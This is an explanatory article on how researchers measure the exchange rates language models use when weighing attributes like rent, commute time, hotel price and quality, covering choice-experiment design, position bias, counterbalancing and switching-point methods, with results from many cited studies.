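# Measuring how language models weigh competing attributes in everyday decisions

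## What it means to weigh attributes, and why this is measured in language models

Suppose two apartments differ only in rent and commute. Apartment A costs €900 a month and is 40 minutes from work, while apartment B costs €1,000 and is 20 minutes away. A renter who chooses B values the shorter commute at €100 a month or more, and one who chooses A values it at €100 or less. A single choice gives only a lower or an upper bound, but further choices at other rents can narrow the range. If a renter takes B at €1,000 but turns it down at €1,150, the shorter commute is worth between €100 and €250 a month to them.

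Psychologists and economists have studied people through such choices for decades. Researchers now give the same kind of choice to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models recommend and buy things for their users. The terms come from the earlier research. An *attribute* is a feature on which options differ, here the rent and the commuting time. A *weight* is how strongly a difference on one attribute affects the choice. The *exchange rate* between two attributes is the amount of one that a chooser gives up for one unit of the other. For a renter who finds A and B equally good, it is €5 of monthly rent per minute of commute. Economists call an exchange rate expressed in money a *willingness to pay*.

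*Utility* is the overall score of an option once every attribute has its weight. In the textbook account, which Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, take as their starting point, a consumer picks the option with the highest utility that the budget allows. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, write the score for a jar of jam as its quality times a weight, minus its price times another weight. For the apartments, where both attributes are costs, the same formula reads:

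utility = −(weight on rent × rent) − (weight on time × minutes)

With a weight of 1 per euro and 6 per minute, A scores −1,140 and B scores −1,120, so B wins. If the weight on time is lowered to 4, A wins with −1,060 against −1,080. Only the ratio of the weights determines which option wins, so doubling both would change neither result. B wins whenever the weight on time is more than five times the weight on rent.

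The absolute size of the weights matters when choices are noisy, which economists model by adding a random term to the utility. With large weights, the chooser gives the same answer nearly every time, while small weights make the choice close to random. Two models can therefore have the same exchange rate but differ in how consistently they follow it. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) estimated both from the hotel bookings of 28 language models and found that how consistently a model chose did not predict whether it favoured cheap rooms or good ones (a correlation of −0.09).

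A utility fitted to choices summarizes those choices. It does not imply that a model wants a short commute, or even that it adds anything up. The weighted sum is a *compensatory rule*, meaning that a large enough advantage on one attribute can make up for a disadvantage on another. Under a *noncompensatory rule*, some disadvantages cannot be made up for, however good the option is otherwise. A renter who refuses any commute over 30 minutes takes B, and so does a renter who values the 20 minutes at €150. A low enough rent on A would change only the second renter's choice.

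### What research on people contributes

Choosing by weighted sum can take a lot of computation. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that economists had no evidence that people do, or could do, such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed that people simplify by sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and looking for an option that is sure to be satisfactory. A homeowner, for example, might settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price and sell to the first buyer who offers more. Simon roughly estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game can unfold in about 10^24 legal ways, but a player who searches only for clearly won positions may need to examine fewer than a hundred. Psychologists call this idea bounded rationality.

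Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, studied when and how people simplify decisions, which they treated as a balance of effort against accuracy. Sixteen students chose among gambles, four at a time, on a screen that hid every number until the student moved the mouse over it. The students looked at an average of 35 items per decision with no time limit and 17 when they had 15 seconds. Under the time limit they also read faster and spent slightly more of their time on the likeliest outcome (40% against 37%), which corresponds to the most important attribute in this design. Changing the gambles had a larger effect. When one outcome was far likelier than the others, its share of the students' time rose from 34% to 44%, and they compared the options on one attribute at a time much more often. The sample was small and the choices were bets, but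 the study compared each student's behavior across conditions, which supports its main finding that the same person weighs everything in one problem and takes a shortcut in another. Payne and colleagues also cite earlier work in which shortcuts became more common as the number of options grew, so weights estimated from choices between two apartments may not describe how people choose among forty.

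The weights also depend on how the question is asked. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) recounts an experiment in which people chose between two highway safety programs, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same table with one number missing and filled it in to make the two programs equally attractive. Their answers imply which program they would have chosen, and only 4% of these implied choices favored the program that saved more lives. It is hard to say which figure reflects the true weight people put on a life. Slovic argues that people often have no stored preference and construct one while they respond. The situation also matters. In the theory that Sun and colleagues test, a shopper in an organic farm store thinks of jam as a treat and attends to quality, while the same shopper in a convenience store attends to price.

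Asking people for their weights would be simpler, but researchers disagree about how well it works. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had people choose repeatedly among hypothetical high schools and then state how much each attribute had counted. Across four studies, the stated weights correlated with the weights behind the choices at only .34 to .54, and would have led to a different school in 16% to 21% of decisions. Part of that gap is measurement error, since even simulated respondents who applied their stated weights perfectly had a correlation of .79 in the first study, compared with .52 for real people.

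*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports much better self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between options with nine attributes each, and the average correlation was .80 and .86 in two studies of rental homes and .57 in one of films. One reason may be that Morris and colleagues first worked out how each person had chosen. Only 40% had used a full weighted sum, and a method that assumes one for everybody will misjudge the rest. Morris and colleagues also correlated the nine weights within each person, whereas Cash and Oppenheimer correlated the weights for one attribute at a time across people. Someone may know that size matters more to them than traffic without knowing whether size matters more to them than to their neighbour. Stated weights clearly hold some information, but not enough to replace choices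 as the evidence.

### Why researchers put such choices to models

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents (models that act on websites as well as answer questions) help users choose products and complete the purchase. Only a limited number of US subscribers have it so far, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026). InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти вирішуватимуть, що купувати* (2026) reports that the user sees the seller, the items and the total, and has to confirm before any money moves.

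Using AI for shopping advice is already common, but most people do not yet trust it to pay for them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. LAist's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) cites a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend. Even when users make the purchase themselves, the model has already weighed price against quality among options they may never see.

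Such choices often have no correct answer. A user who asks for a hotel gives a budget, a minimum star rating and perhaps a neighbourhood, and several hotels usually qualify. Kireyev gives the example of two rooms in New York, a three-star at $148 with a guest score of 8.0 and a four-star at $281 with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper room, while Phi-4 Mini and Gemma3 4B chose the more expensive one. Neither choice was a mistake. Across the whole set of tasks, GPT-5.4 booked at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393, from identical listings.

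The usual tests of agents don't measure this, because they score whether the agent finished the task. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in a simulated web shop with two product pages open, and each run ended when the agent put either product in the cart. One model, o4 Mini, was 81 percentage points more likely to take a product when it had the higher customer rating. GPT-4.1 Nano hardly responded to ratings and was 89 points more likely to take whichever product it had viewed first. Both models would pass a test that scored only task completion. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the two studies, so the figures describe the models tested and are weak evidence of what an agent would buy today.

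### Three questions that studies often mix

"How does the model weigh price against time?" can mean at least three things, and each calls for a different experiment.

How a model weighs attributes can mean what it chooses by default. A researcher describes apartments A and B, says nothing about the tenant, and records the answer. If the model keeps choosing B, its choices imply an exchange rate of at least €5 a minute. No standard makes that rate right or wrong, though a model can still be inconsistent about it. Kireyev's hotel tasks measure default choices, as does a case study in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), which checked whether models choosing among Amazon sellers picked the one with the lowest price, the best rating or the most reviews.

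It can also mean whether the model follows a particular user's tradeoffs, in which case there is a right answer. If a tenant values the 20 minutes at €60 a month, the model should recommend A, however reasonable B looks. The model can fail by not finding out what the user wants or by not applying it. *Beyond expert users* (2026) suggests that models have trouble finding out. Five models recommended products well when they had the user's complete preferences from the start, but none did as well when it had to learn the preferences in conversation.

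Applying a user's stated priorities is also difficult. When Cherep and colleagues added one-line profiles to their shopping task, such as "The user is on a tight budget", the stated priority dominated the models' choices and largely suppressed the effect of the other attributes. But a tenant on a tight budget may still be willing to pay €20 more a month to save 20 minutes, and a model that treats the profile as an instruction to minimise rent will not offer that option.

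A third question is whether the model can predict what people would choose. Market researchers would like to survey models instead of people, and for that purpose the right answer is whatever real people would pick. Kireyev notes that most earlier work estimating preferences from models' choices had this aim, unlike *PriceBench*. This skill is separate from the other two. A model could correctly predict that most tenants choose B and recommend A when told nothing about the tenant, but neither result would show how well it serves an individual tenant.

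A result about one question can be mistaken for an answer to another. Cherep and colleagues also gave their product pairs to 30 people. A lower price raised the chance that people chose a product by 9 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero in that sample. For 13 of the 17 models, the increase was 15 to 34 points. This difference does not show that the models give price too much weight, because a group of people can have a weak average preference when its members have strong and opposite ones. If half of all tenants value the 20 minutes at €50 and half at €150, the group splits evenly between A and B although every tenant has a firm preference. A model that chose at random would reproduce that split but, on average, give half of its users the wrong apartment.

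## Writing the choices and putting them to the model

Researchers estimate an exchange rate from many choices like the one between apartments A and B, each with different numbers. This kind of study is called a *discrete choice experiment*, or choice-based conjoint analysis in market research. The researcher picks the attributes and gives each one a few values, called *levels*. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) notes that the full set of combinations soon grows too large to ask about, so the researcher shows only some of them. Most of the design rules come from surveys of people, but language models need some extra rules, mainly because a model can choose without responding to what the options offer.

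### Choosing attributes, levels and pairs

Attributes can come from real products or from an earlier study. Kireyev started with 179 real New York hotels and drew a new price from a hotel's listed range each time it appeared. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reused the room features and prices from a 2015 survey of hotel guests in Hong Kong, so its results could be compared with the guests'. Invented profiles give more control, but they can become implausible. *Using discrete choice experiments to measure preferences*, a guide for health researchers, advises leaving out implausible combinations, such as a clinic that is free, never closes and is next to everyone's house.

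The levels should lie on both sides of the likely exchange rate. If a model values the 20 minutes at about €100, it will always take the nearer apartment at a rent gap of €10 and the cheaper one at a gap of €1,000. Neither result narrows the estimate much. Nobody knows the rate in advance, so a small trial run helps.

In a dominated pair, one option is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. If one apartment is both cheaper and nearer, choosing it doesn't show how much extra rent the model would accept for a shorter commute. When a computer draws rents and commutes independently from a wide range, about half of all pairs are dominated. Adding attributes makes dominated pairs rarer, but they would still make up about 19% of random pairs of the 480 possible rooms in the hotel study, assuming that guests prefer higher floors. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial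 Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, kept only pairs in which each option was better on at least one of four attributes.

Attributes should also vary independently. In a real city, apartments near the office cost more and may also be newer. A model that keeps choosing the expensive ones could be responding to the commute, the apartment's age or the price itself, and no statistical method can separate features that always move together. Survey designers therefore aim for *orthogonality*, which *Rural job preferences of graduate class medical students in Ethiopia* defines as every level of one attribute appearing equally often with every level of each other attribute. With only two attributes, removing dominated pairs conflicts with this aim, because every remaining pair sets a lower rent against a shorter commute. The sizes of the gaps can still vary independently. Crossing rent gaps of €50,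 €100, €150 and €200 with time gaps of 10, 20 and 30 minutes gives 12 pairs with break-even rates from €1.67 to €20 a minute.

Even then, the model may infer more from a price than the researcher intended. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini to fill in missing details of a shopping trip and changed only the price of the product. At higher prices, the model also filled in higher prices for competing products and for the customer's last purchase. Simulated purchases first rose and then fell as the price went up, whereas purchases in a survey of about 1,000 people only fell. Stating the competitor's price made the model rely too heavily on it. In the Coca-Cola example, simulated customers bought if and only if the price was no higher than the competitor's. Telling the model that the price had been set at random worked better, and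 reduced the prediction error in every model tested, by 1% to over 60%.

That study was about predicting people, but the problem probably extends to a model's own choices. A very low rent may suggest damp walls, and the estimated weight on rent would then reflect both the cost and the suspected damp. Kireyev found a pattern that fits this in several models, most clearly GPT-5.4 Nano, which preferred rooms priced just above the cheapest tenth to the cheapest ones.

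A few dominated pairs should go back in as *dominance tests*, since they have a correct answer. *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening* gave each participant one such test along with eight real tradeoffs. Fatigue isn't a concern with models, so a researcher can include more tests, with both large and small gaps. Small gaps can be hard for models. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), when one of several otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7% of the time. A researcher can also check the model's choices by including an attribute that should not matter. Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the thickness of the border on its label, and in their fitted model border thickness was the main influence on only 1.1% of choices.

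### Two options or many

With two options, each answer gives a bound on the exchange rate, and the options can appear in only two orders, which makes order easy to balance. But shopping agents usually see longer lists, and results from pairs carry over only partly. Kireyev used weights estimated from pairs of hotels to predict choices among five, and 42% to 52% of the predictions were correct, compared with 20% for guessing.

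Adding options to a list can also change the odds between the options already on it. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option, sort bank customers' messages and similar texts by topic. Adding an off-topic third label typically changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 1.2, beyond the random variation between runs, although the new label received at most 0.1% of the probability. With 255 labels, the factor was nearly 3.

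*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of options from 5 to 160 in questions with one correct answer. Accuracy fell, and the models increasingly picked options near the top of the list. With 160 options, comparing them in small groups or combining answers from shuffled lists raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The questions were not about consumer choices, but the results suggest estimating weights from pairs and then testing them on lists as long as those the agent will see.

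### What the model reads and how it answers

The same apartments can appear as sentences, a table, a web page or structured data such as JSON, a format that programs use to exchange information. Kireyev used plain text with one attribute per line, so that no price stood out, and then retested six models with JSON and with the price first. The models kept nearly the same ranking, but the dollar values changed. Web pages are closer to what many agents see, but a model may choose an expensive product there because it misread a price. Asking it to list the prices separately would reveal such a mistake.

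The instructions also determine whose choice the model is making. In Kireyev's prompt, the model is simply booking a room. In the hotel study by Reusens and colleagues, it decides for a user who relies on it. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024) asks it to act like a random person, which measures its prediction of what people would choose. In Kireyev's retest, adding even a mild description of a client raised the value that all six models placed on quality. For Gemma2 9B, the value of one extra point of guest score rose from $70 to $215.

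Asking the model for a single letter takes little compute and makes scoring easy. Letting it reason first can change the result a great deal. When Kireyev tested this with five models, the value of a point of guest score fell in all of them, from $1,020 to $147 for Phi-4 Mini. Neither figure is the true one, so if the agent will reason before it buys, the experiment should let it reason too.

A forced choice can also hide refusals. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas, many of them about work, and asked for a one-letter answer. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 74 of 720 times when called directly through the provider's API, but never through the provider's command-line client. Adding a typical agent's instructions produced the same compliance.

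*Temperature* controls how much randomness goes into an answer. At zero, the model gives its most likely answer nearly every time, so asking again adds little. At higher temperatures, repeated answers show how close the choice was, but it takes a fairly large number of them. With 40 answers, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. More repeats can't replace more pairs, because even a thousand answers about apartments A and B test only one rate, €5 a minute. Freedman and Toni split their budget between pairs and repeats, with 400 pairs in four versions each and three answers to every version.

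Some providers also report the probability a model assigns to each answer letter. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) uses these probabilities instead of sampling answers, so a single call shows whether a choice was close. The method requires the model to give the letter before any reasoning. Not every provider gives access to the probabilities, so Sun and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash out of part of their analysis.

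### Position and label bias

Models often favor an option because of its place in the list or the letter attached to it. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, measured both effects in a 2023 version of GPT-4. They asked the model which of two sets of items, such as countries, was closer to a third, and varied the order and the labels separately. GPT-4 chose the first-listed set 63% of the time and the set labeled B over the one labeled C 74% of the time. Without bias, both figures would be 50%.

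Newer models do better on average, but not reliably. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects, except in GPT-5 mini, which leaned 16 points toward the first-listed answer when it restated its view freely and 23 points toward the last-listed one in yes/no questions. A correction derived from one model or question form may therefore be wrong for another. *GYROval* (2026) reports that researchers also disagree about whether an answer's letter or its position matters more.

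Warning the model does not solve the problem. Brucks and Toubia told GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 that the order and labels were random, and the bias remained. Allouah and colleagues had no more success when they told shopping agents to ignore position. What worked for Brucks and Toubia was *counterbalancing*, which means showing every combination of order and label and averaging the answers. For the two apartments there are four versions:

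| Version | Listed first | Listed second | Answer if the model prefers the short commute | Answer if it always picks the first | Answer if it always picks "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: €900, 40 min | B: €1,000, 20 min | B | A | A |
| 2 | A: €1,000, 20 min | B: €900, 40 min | A | A | A |
| 3 | B: €900, 40 min | A: €1,000, 20 min | A | B | A |
| 4 | B: €1,000, 20 min | A: €900, 40 min | B | B | A |

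Many studies use only versions 1 and 2, which doubles the number of prompts instead of quadrupling it. Both biases still cancel in the average, but the researcher can't tell them apart. Researchers can also swap the order of rent and commute within each description, as Freedman and Toni did.

Averaging is not the only option. *DIAL* (2026), a method for models that judge other models' answers, estimates the bias as a separate quantity. Suppose a model picks the €1,000 apartment 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) are 2.20 and 0.41, and the method treats them as

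2.20 = preference + bias  
0.41 = preference − bias

The preference is then 1.30 and the bias 0.90. A preference of 1.30 means the model would choose the €1,000 apartment 79% of the time if position had no effect, slightly more than the plain average of 75%.

With more options, complete counterbalancing soon becomes impractical, since five apartments have 120 possible orders. A common shortcut is to rotate the list. Apartments P, Q and R then appear as PQR, QRP and RPQ, and each takes every position once. But P comes directly before Q twice, while Q never comes directly before P. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) compared rotation with a Williams design, which also balances how often each option directly follows each of the others. On six-option questions, the Williams design reduced the error due to order by 61% for one 2026 model and 40% for another, relative to rotation, although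 the absolute gains were small.

### When a fixed answer looks like indifference

Counterbalancing can also hide a model that ignores the options altogether. Here are three models, each asked 20 times in each order:

| Model | Picks the €1,000 apartment when it is first | Picks it when it is second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the short commute | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Is indifferent | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
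| Always picks the first | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 50% |

The last model's answers don't establish an exchange rate. Their average suggests that the model has no preference between the two apartments, which would imply a rate of €5 a minute, but any preference fits these answers if the bias is large enough. The log-odds method can't recover a rate either, for the same reason.

This happens with recent models. In one of the dilemmas used by Won and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 20 times in both arrangements, so averaging the two arrangements gave exactly 50%. When they used a client that left DeepSeek-V4-Flash little room to reason, it mostly gave the same letter in both arrangements on all 18 dilemmas. With reasoning enabled, it did so on only 22% of them.

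To detect the problem, a researcher counts the pairs for which the model's most frequent letter is the same in both orders. With 20 answers per order, an indifferent model would meet this condition by chance in about 34% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 met it in 9 of 18 dilemmas, too few to rule out chance. Won and colleagues recommend reporting this count next to every average and treating an average near 50% as uninterpretable until the researcher has used the count to rule out a fixed answer.

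Kireyev used a simpler screen and excluded any model that picked the first-listed hotel less than 15% or more than 85% of the time. Five of the 28 models failed, picking the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time. All five were small models with publicly available weights. Raising the temperature to 0.7 did not make any of them usable.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets the same behavior differently, arguing that many models express indifference in a forced choice by always answering "A". GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. Averaging over both orders also made the models' choices fit a utility function much better, as this explanation predicts. The explanation is plausible for close calls, and it can be tested. A model that is indifferent between apartments at €900 and €1,000 should choose the cheaper one in both orders when its rent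 drops to €500, and it should pass dominance tests. The five models in Kireyev's study kept choosing the first hotel across thousands of tasks with widely different prices, which is hard to explain as indifference.

### Who wrote the options, and has the model seen them before?

Experiments with thousands of options often use another model to write them. For Sun and colleagues' jam-style benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the product descriptions and GPT-5.4 scored their quality. The two models' scores correlated at 0.96, and the researchers checked a tenth of them by hand. This is good evidence that the better descriptions sound better to a language model, but weaker evidence of how much better they would seem to a shopper. Another limitation is that GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested.

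Sun and colleagues kept competing descriptions within five words of each other and left out brand names. When Reusens and colleagues cut the description of the hotel club to a bare mention, its estimated value to Llama 3.3 70B fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. The cut also removed the references to breakfast and evening cocktails, so the test changed the information as well as the length. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) makes the general point that rewording a prompt can change the problem even when every attribute keeps its value.

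Reusing a published experiment carries another risk, because famous ones, such as the highway safety programs that Slovic describes, are probably in the model's training data. If the model gives the same answer as most people did, it may be reproducing the published result. The hotel study also took its attributes from a published survey, but its models did not repeat the published values. Their values for club access ranged from HK$849 to HK$1,874, compared with HK$437 for the guests. Close agreement would have been harder to interpret. The best check is to keep the structure of the problem and change the product and the numbers. If the model matches the published result only in the original version, memorization is a likely explanation.

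### A checklist for someone else's design

*Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that researchers use very different prompts, settings and ways of extracting answers, and report them inconsistently. These questions help in judging a particular study:

- Was the model choosing by default, choosing for a described user, or predicting people? Do the conclusions stick to that?
- Could price stand in for quality, or could a low price suggest a defect that the description leaves out?
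- Does the estimated exchange rate lie within the range of the pairs? If not, it is an extrapolation.
- How often did the model fail dominance tests, and how small were the gaps?
- Did every pair appear in both orders, and can a reader see the results for each order?
- What happened to refusals, and to models that answered by position?
- Do the page format, the length of the list and the room for reasoning match the use that the authors have in mind?
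- Who wrote and scored the options, and did the same model also take the test?
- If the experiment was already public, did the authors try a disguised version?
- Do they give the exact model version, the way they accessed it, the temperature and the number of answers per pair?

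## Finding the price at which a model changes its mind

The simplest way to measure an exchange rate is to vary one apartment's rent and hold everything else fixed. Apartment A stays at €900 and 40 minutes, B stays at 20 minutes, and the researcher raises B's rent a little at a time. If a model takes B at €1,120 but not at €1,140, it values the 20-minute difference at €220 to €240 a month, or €11 to €12 per minute. The rent at which the answer changes is the *switching point*.

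If the model switches only once, repeatedly halving the price range finds the switching point quickly, and five questions narrow a €640 range to €20. Asking at every €20 step takes 33 questions, but only the full series can show that the model switches only once.

Asking the model outright for a price, as *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) does, is quicker still, but it is a different question and may get a different answer. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model identified which question in a series would first make it switch. When asked how it had arrived at this answer, it replied that it had given a typical human-like response. If so, it was predicting what people would do rather than reporting its own choices.

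When answers are noisy, the share of B answers slides down over a range of rents. Researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the answers, by a method called logistic regression, and take the rent at which the curve passes 50%. For example:

share choosing B = 1 / (1 + e^((rent − 1,130) / 10))

This model chooses B 73% of the time at €1,120 and 27% of the time at €1,140. If the curve's scale were 50 instead of 10, the switching point would still be €1,130, but the model would choose B only 55% of the time at €1,120. The curve therefore shows both the price at which the model switches and how sharply its choices change around that price.

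### What a sound switching point looks like

Fitting a curve produces an estimate for almost any set of answers, so the researcher should check the raw answers first. As B's price rises, the model should stop choosing B at some point and not choose it again at higher prices. This switch should happen at about the same price when the researcher repeats the series, and at a different price when the time saving changes. If saving 20 minutes is worth €230, saving 10 minutes should be worth less, though not necessarily half as much.

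If the model takes B at €1,100, refuses it at €1,120 and takes it again at €1,140, no single price describes its choices. A model that never switches gives only a bound. Taking B at every rent up to €1,200 could mean that the 20 minutes are worth more than €300, but the model may also be refusing all commutes over half an hour, or always answering "B". A refusal at exactly €1,100, with acceptances at €1,090 and €1,110, suggests that the model is reacting to the round number.

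### Paying users to wait, walk or go hungry

In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ran this kind of test on six models. Each model played an assistant that makes all of a user's decisions. In the first scenario, the user has just arrived at a prepaid appointment and can get money back by waiting. In the others, the user can walk to a different location, wait longer for a food delivery with nothing to eat at home, or accept a painful electric shock. The model answered only "Yes" or "No". To find each price, the researchers made offers from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps, each about 10% above the last, and repeated every offer five times.

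Most models had a sharp boundary between refusing and accepting, so the method usually gave a usable price, but the prices differed widely between models. The price of an hour's wait for the appointment was €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For an hour's wait for food, Claude's price was €52.47, while Mixtral 8x22B accepted even the smallest offer. For a shock at half of the user's pain tolerance, four models had prices between €1 and €5, GPT-4o's price was about €149, and Mixtral refused €1,000.

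Llama 3.3 70B's price for the hour was one of the most repeatable, but it probably meant little. It was €0.96, and it stayed the same when the appointment was with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser. The offers on either side of €1 were €0.93 and €1.02, so Llama may simply have been accepting any offer of at least €1. It also accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1, so its price hardly depended on what the user was giving up.

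Another check is to compare a model's prices across scenarios. Walking five kilometers takes about an hour, and Cedro and colleagues concluded that five of the six models priced the walk and the wait similarly, with GPT-4o as the exception. That conclusion doesn't fit Gemini, whose price for the walk was 13 times its price for the wait, compared with about 4 times for GPT-4o.

An offer of €1,000 to wait zero minutes works as a dominance test, and every model rejected or undervalued such offers in at least one scenario. When the researchers asked why, the models often replied that the offer looked suspicious. People are wary of free money too, so the suspicion isn't absurd, but it means the measured price can reflect a drawback that the researcher never included in the question, like the suspected damp in a very cheap apartment. A general lean toward "No" could produce the same refusals. Rewording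 the question so that "Yes" means declining would help separate the two explanations.

Some models also responded inconsistently to round numbers. DeepSeek V3 in the waiting scenario and Llama in the food scenario tended to refuse at €10, €100 and €1,000, even though they accepted nearby amounts.

### Prompt language and reasoning

Cedro and colleagues then repeated the one-hour wait with changes to the prompt. The largest effects came from translating it. These are the prices in euros:

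| Model | English | English, reasoning first | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | under 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 6.14 | 1.72 | over 1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 1.51 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 3.23 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 0.55 | 90.32 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 10.50 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

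The price rose in 16 of the 18 translated cases. Differences in the cost of living don't explain this well, since Chinese prompts raised the price in four models and lowered it in two. The study's average for Chinese, about €336, is misleading because it counts the two models that refused everything as if they had a price of €1,000. The other four averaged about €4. Because the study used one translation per language, the effect of the language is also hard to separate from the effect of the particular wording.

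The language of the prompt matters in other kinds of choices too. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two OpenAI models simulated real respondents' risk attitudes less accurately when prompted in Chinese than in English, even though the respondents had not answered in English.

Reasoning before answering lowered the price in all six models, though for Llama and Claude the change was small enough to be noise. The drop matches the one in Kireyev's hotel study. Reasoning also made the models less likely to refuse free money, and fewer of them had trouble with round numbers, but the boundaries became noisier.

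The study's margins of error don't account for changes in the prompt's wording or formatting, because they come from resampling the answers to one fixed prompt. That method gives €11.09 ± 0.7 for Claude, but rewriting the prompt in the first person, as if the user were asking for help, lowered Claude's price to €6.74. While debugging, the researchers also found a case in which a single extra or missing space changed Gemini's answer from accept to reject at temperature zero.

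### A repetition on newer models

Several of the same researchers later repeated the one-hour wait test, this time telling the model which country the user was in. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) covered 193 countries, with offers from $1 to $25 in steps of 50 cents. Repeating every offer five times for each country took 47,285 questions per model for each wording of the prompt, but the first wording cost only $2 to $28 per model.

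DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 gave fairly stable prices across three wordings of the prompt. Their prices were higher for users in richer countries, and mean income accounted for about 80% of the variation between countries. GLM-5.2's average price for an hour was $6.30 for users in Europe and $1.10 for users in Africa. A textbook account of time as lost earnings would predict this difference, but users in Africa might consider it unfair. He and colleagues don't take a position on its fairness.

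The other three models were less stable. Mistral Large 3 had average prices of roughly $9 to $18, depending on the continent, under two of the wordings. Under the third, its recorded price was $25 for every country. The researchers recorded any estimate above the highest offer as $25, so this figure is a cap rather than a measured price. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also recorded at $25 for most countries under that wording.

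The number of offers can also affect the estimated price. In a trial with Switzerland, DeepSeek's price was $9.70, $9.80 and $10.00 with 20, 49 and 100 evenly spaced offers. Mistral's price for Afghanistan went from $12.30 to $20.80 and then to $15.00. Each prompt contained only one offer, so the model could not have known how many others there were. Mistral's price probably varied because its answers were irregular, which made the fitted curve depend on which amounts the researchers tested.

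These results suggest that some newer models have a usable switching point while others still don't. Every offer was for a 60-minute wait, so the results don't show whether the newer models would turn down free money or ask for more when the wait is longer. The tests also included small models such as GPT-5.4 Mini, and the strongest models may do better.

### When the prices on offer move the answer

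Asking a model to rank several options can test many prices at once. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) had GPT-4o rank 13 driving options that differed in cost, time and whether there were trucks on the road. The options came from a 2001 study of American drivers. One list included a free 40-minute drive and a 10-minute drive for $2.00, both with trucks. Ranking the faster drive higher implies that saving 30 minutes is worth at least $2.00, or $4 an hour. Another 10-minute drive cost $3.35, which raises the threshold to $6.70 an hour. The researchers estimated one value of time from all such comparisons.

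The prompts varied the traveler's wage, sex, age and education, the purpose of the trip and the level of the prices. This made 768 combinations, with 60 responses for each. GPT-4o gave its ranking before its reasons, so the written reasoning could not have influenced the ranking. The prompt also included a sample ranking to show the format, and this sample may have biased some answers toward the same ranking.

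With the original prices, GPT-4o valued time at $7.92 an hour on average, within the inflation-adjusted human range of $6.02 to $10.56. GPT-4o's values rose only weakly with income, from $6.74 for a traveler earning $15 an hour to $8.77 for one earning $50. In a later version of the study, Yan and colleagues tested three models and found that only some had an average value close to the human one.

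The match looks less impressive when the prices change. Yan and colleagues made five more sets of options that differed only in cost, with the most expensive set costing five times as much as the cheapest. A chooser with a fixed value of time would show the same value for all five. For a woman in her twenties with a degree, traveling on business and earning $25 an hour, the study's fitted equations give about $11 an hour with the cheapest set and $43 with the most expensive. A model that ignored the amounts and always ranked the 13 options in the same order would show a fivefold rise, and GPT-4o's rise was close to that. The researchers' use of prices from the human study probably explains much of why GPT-4o's original figure of $7.92 was close to the human one.

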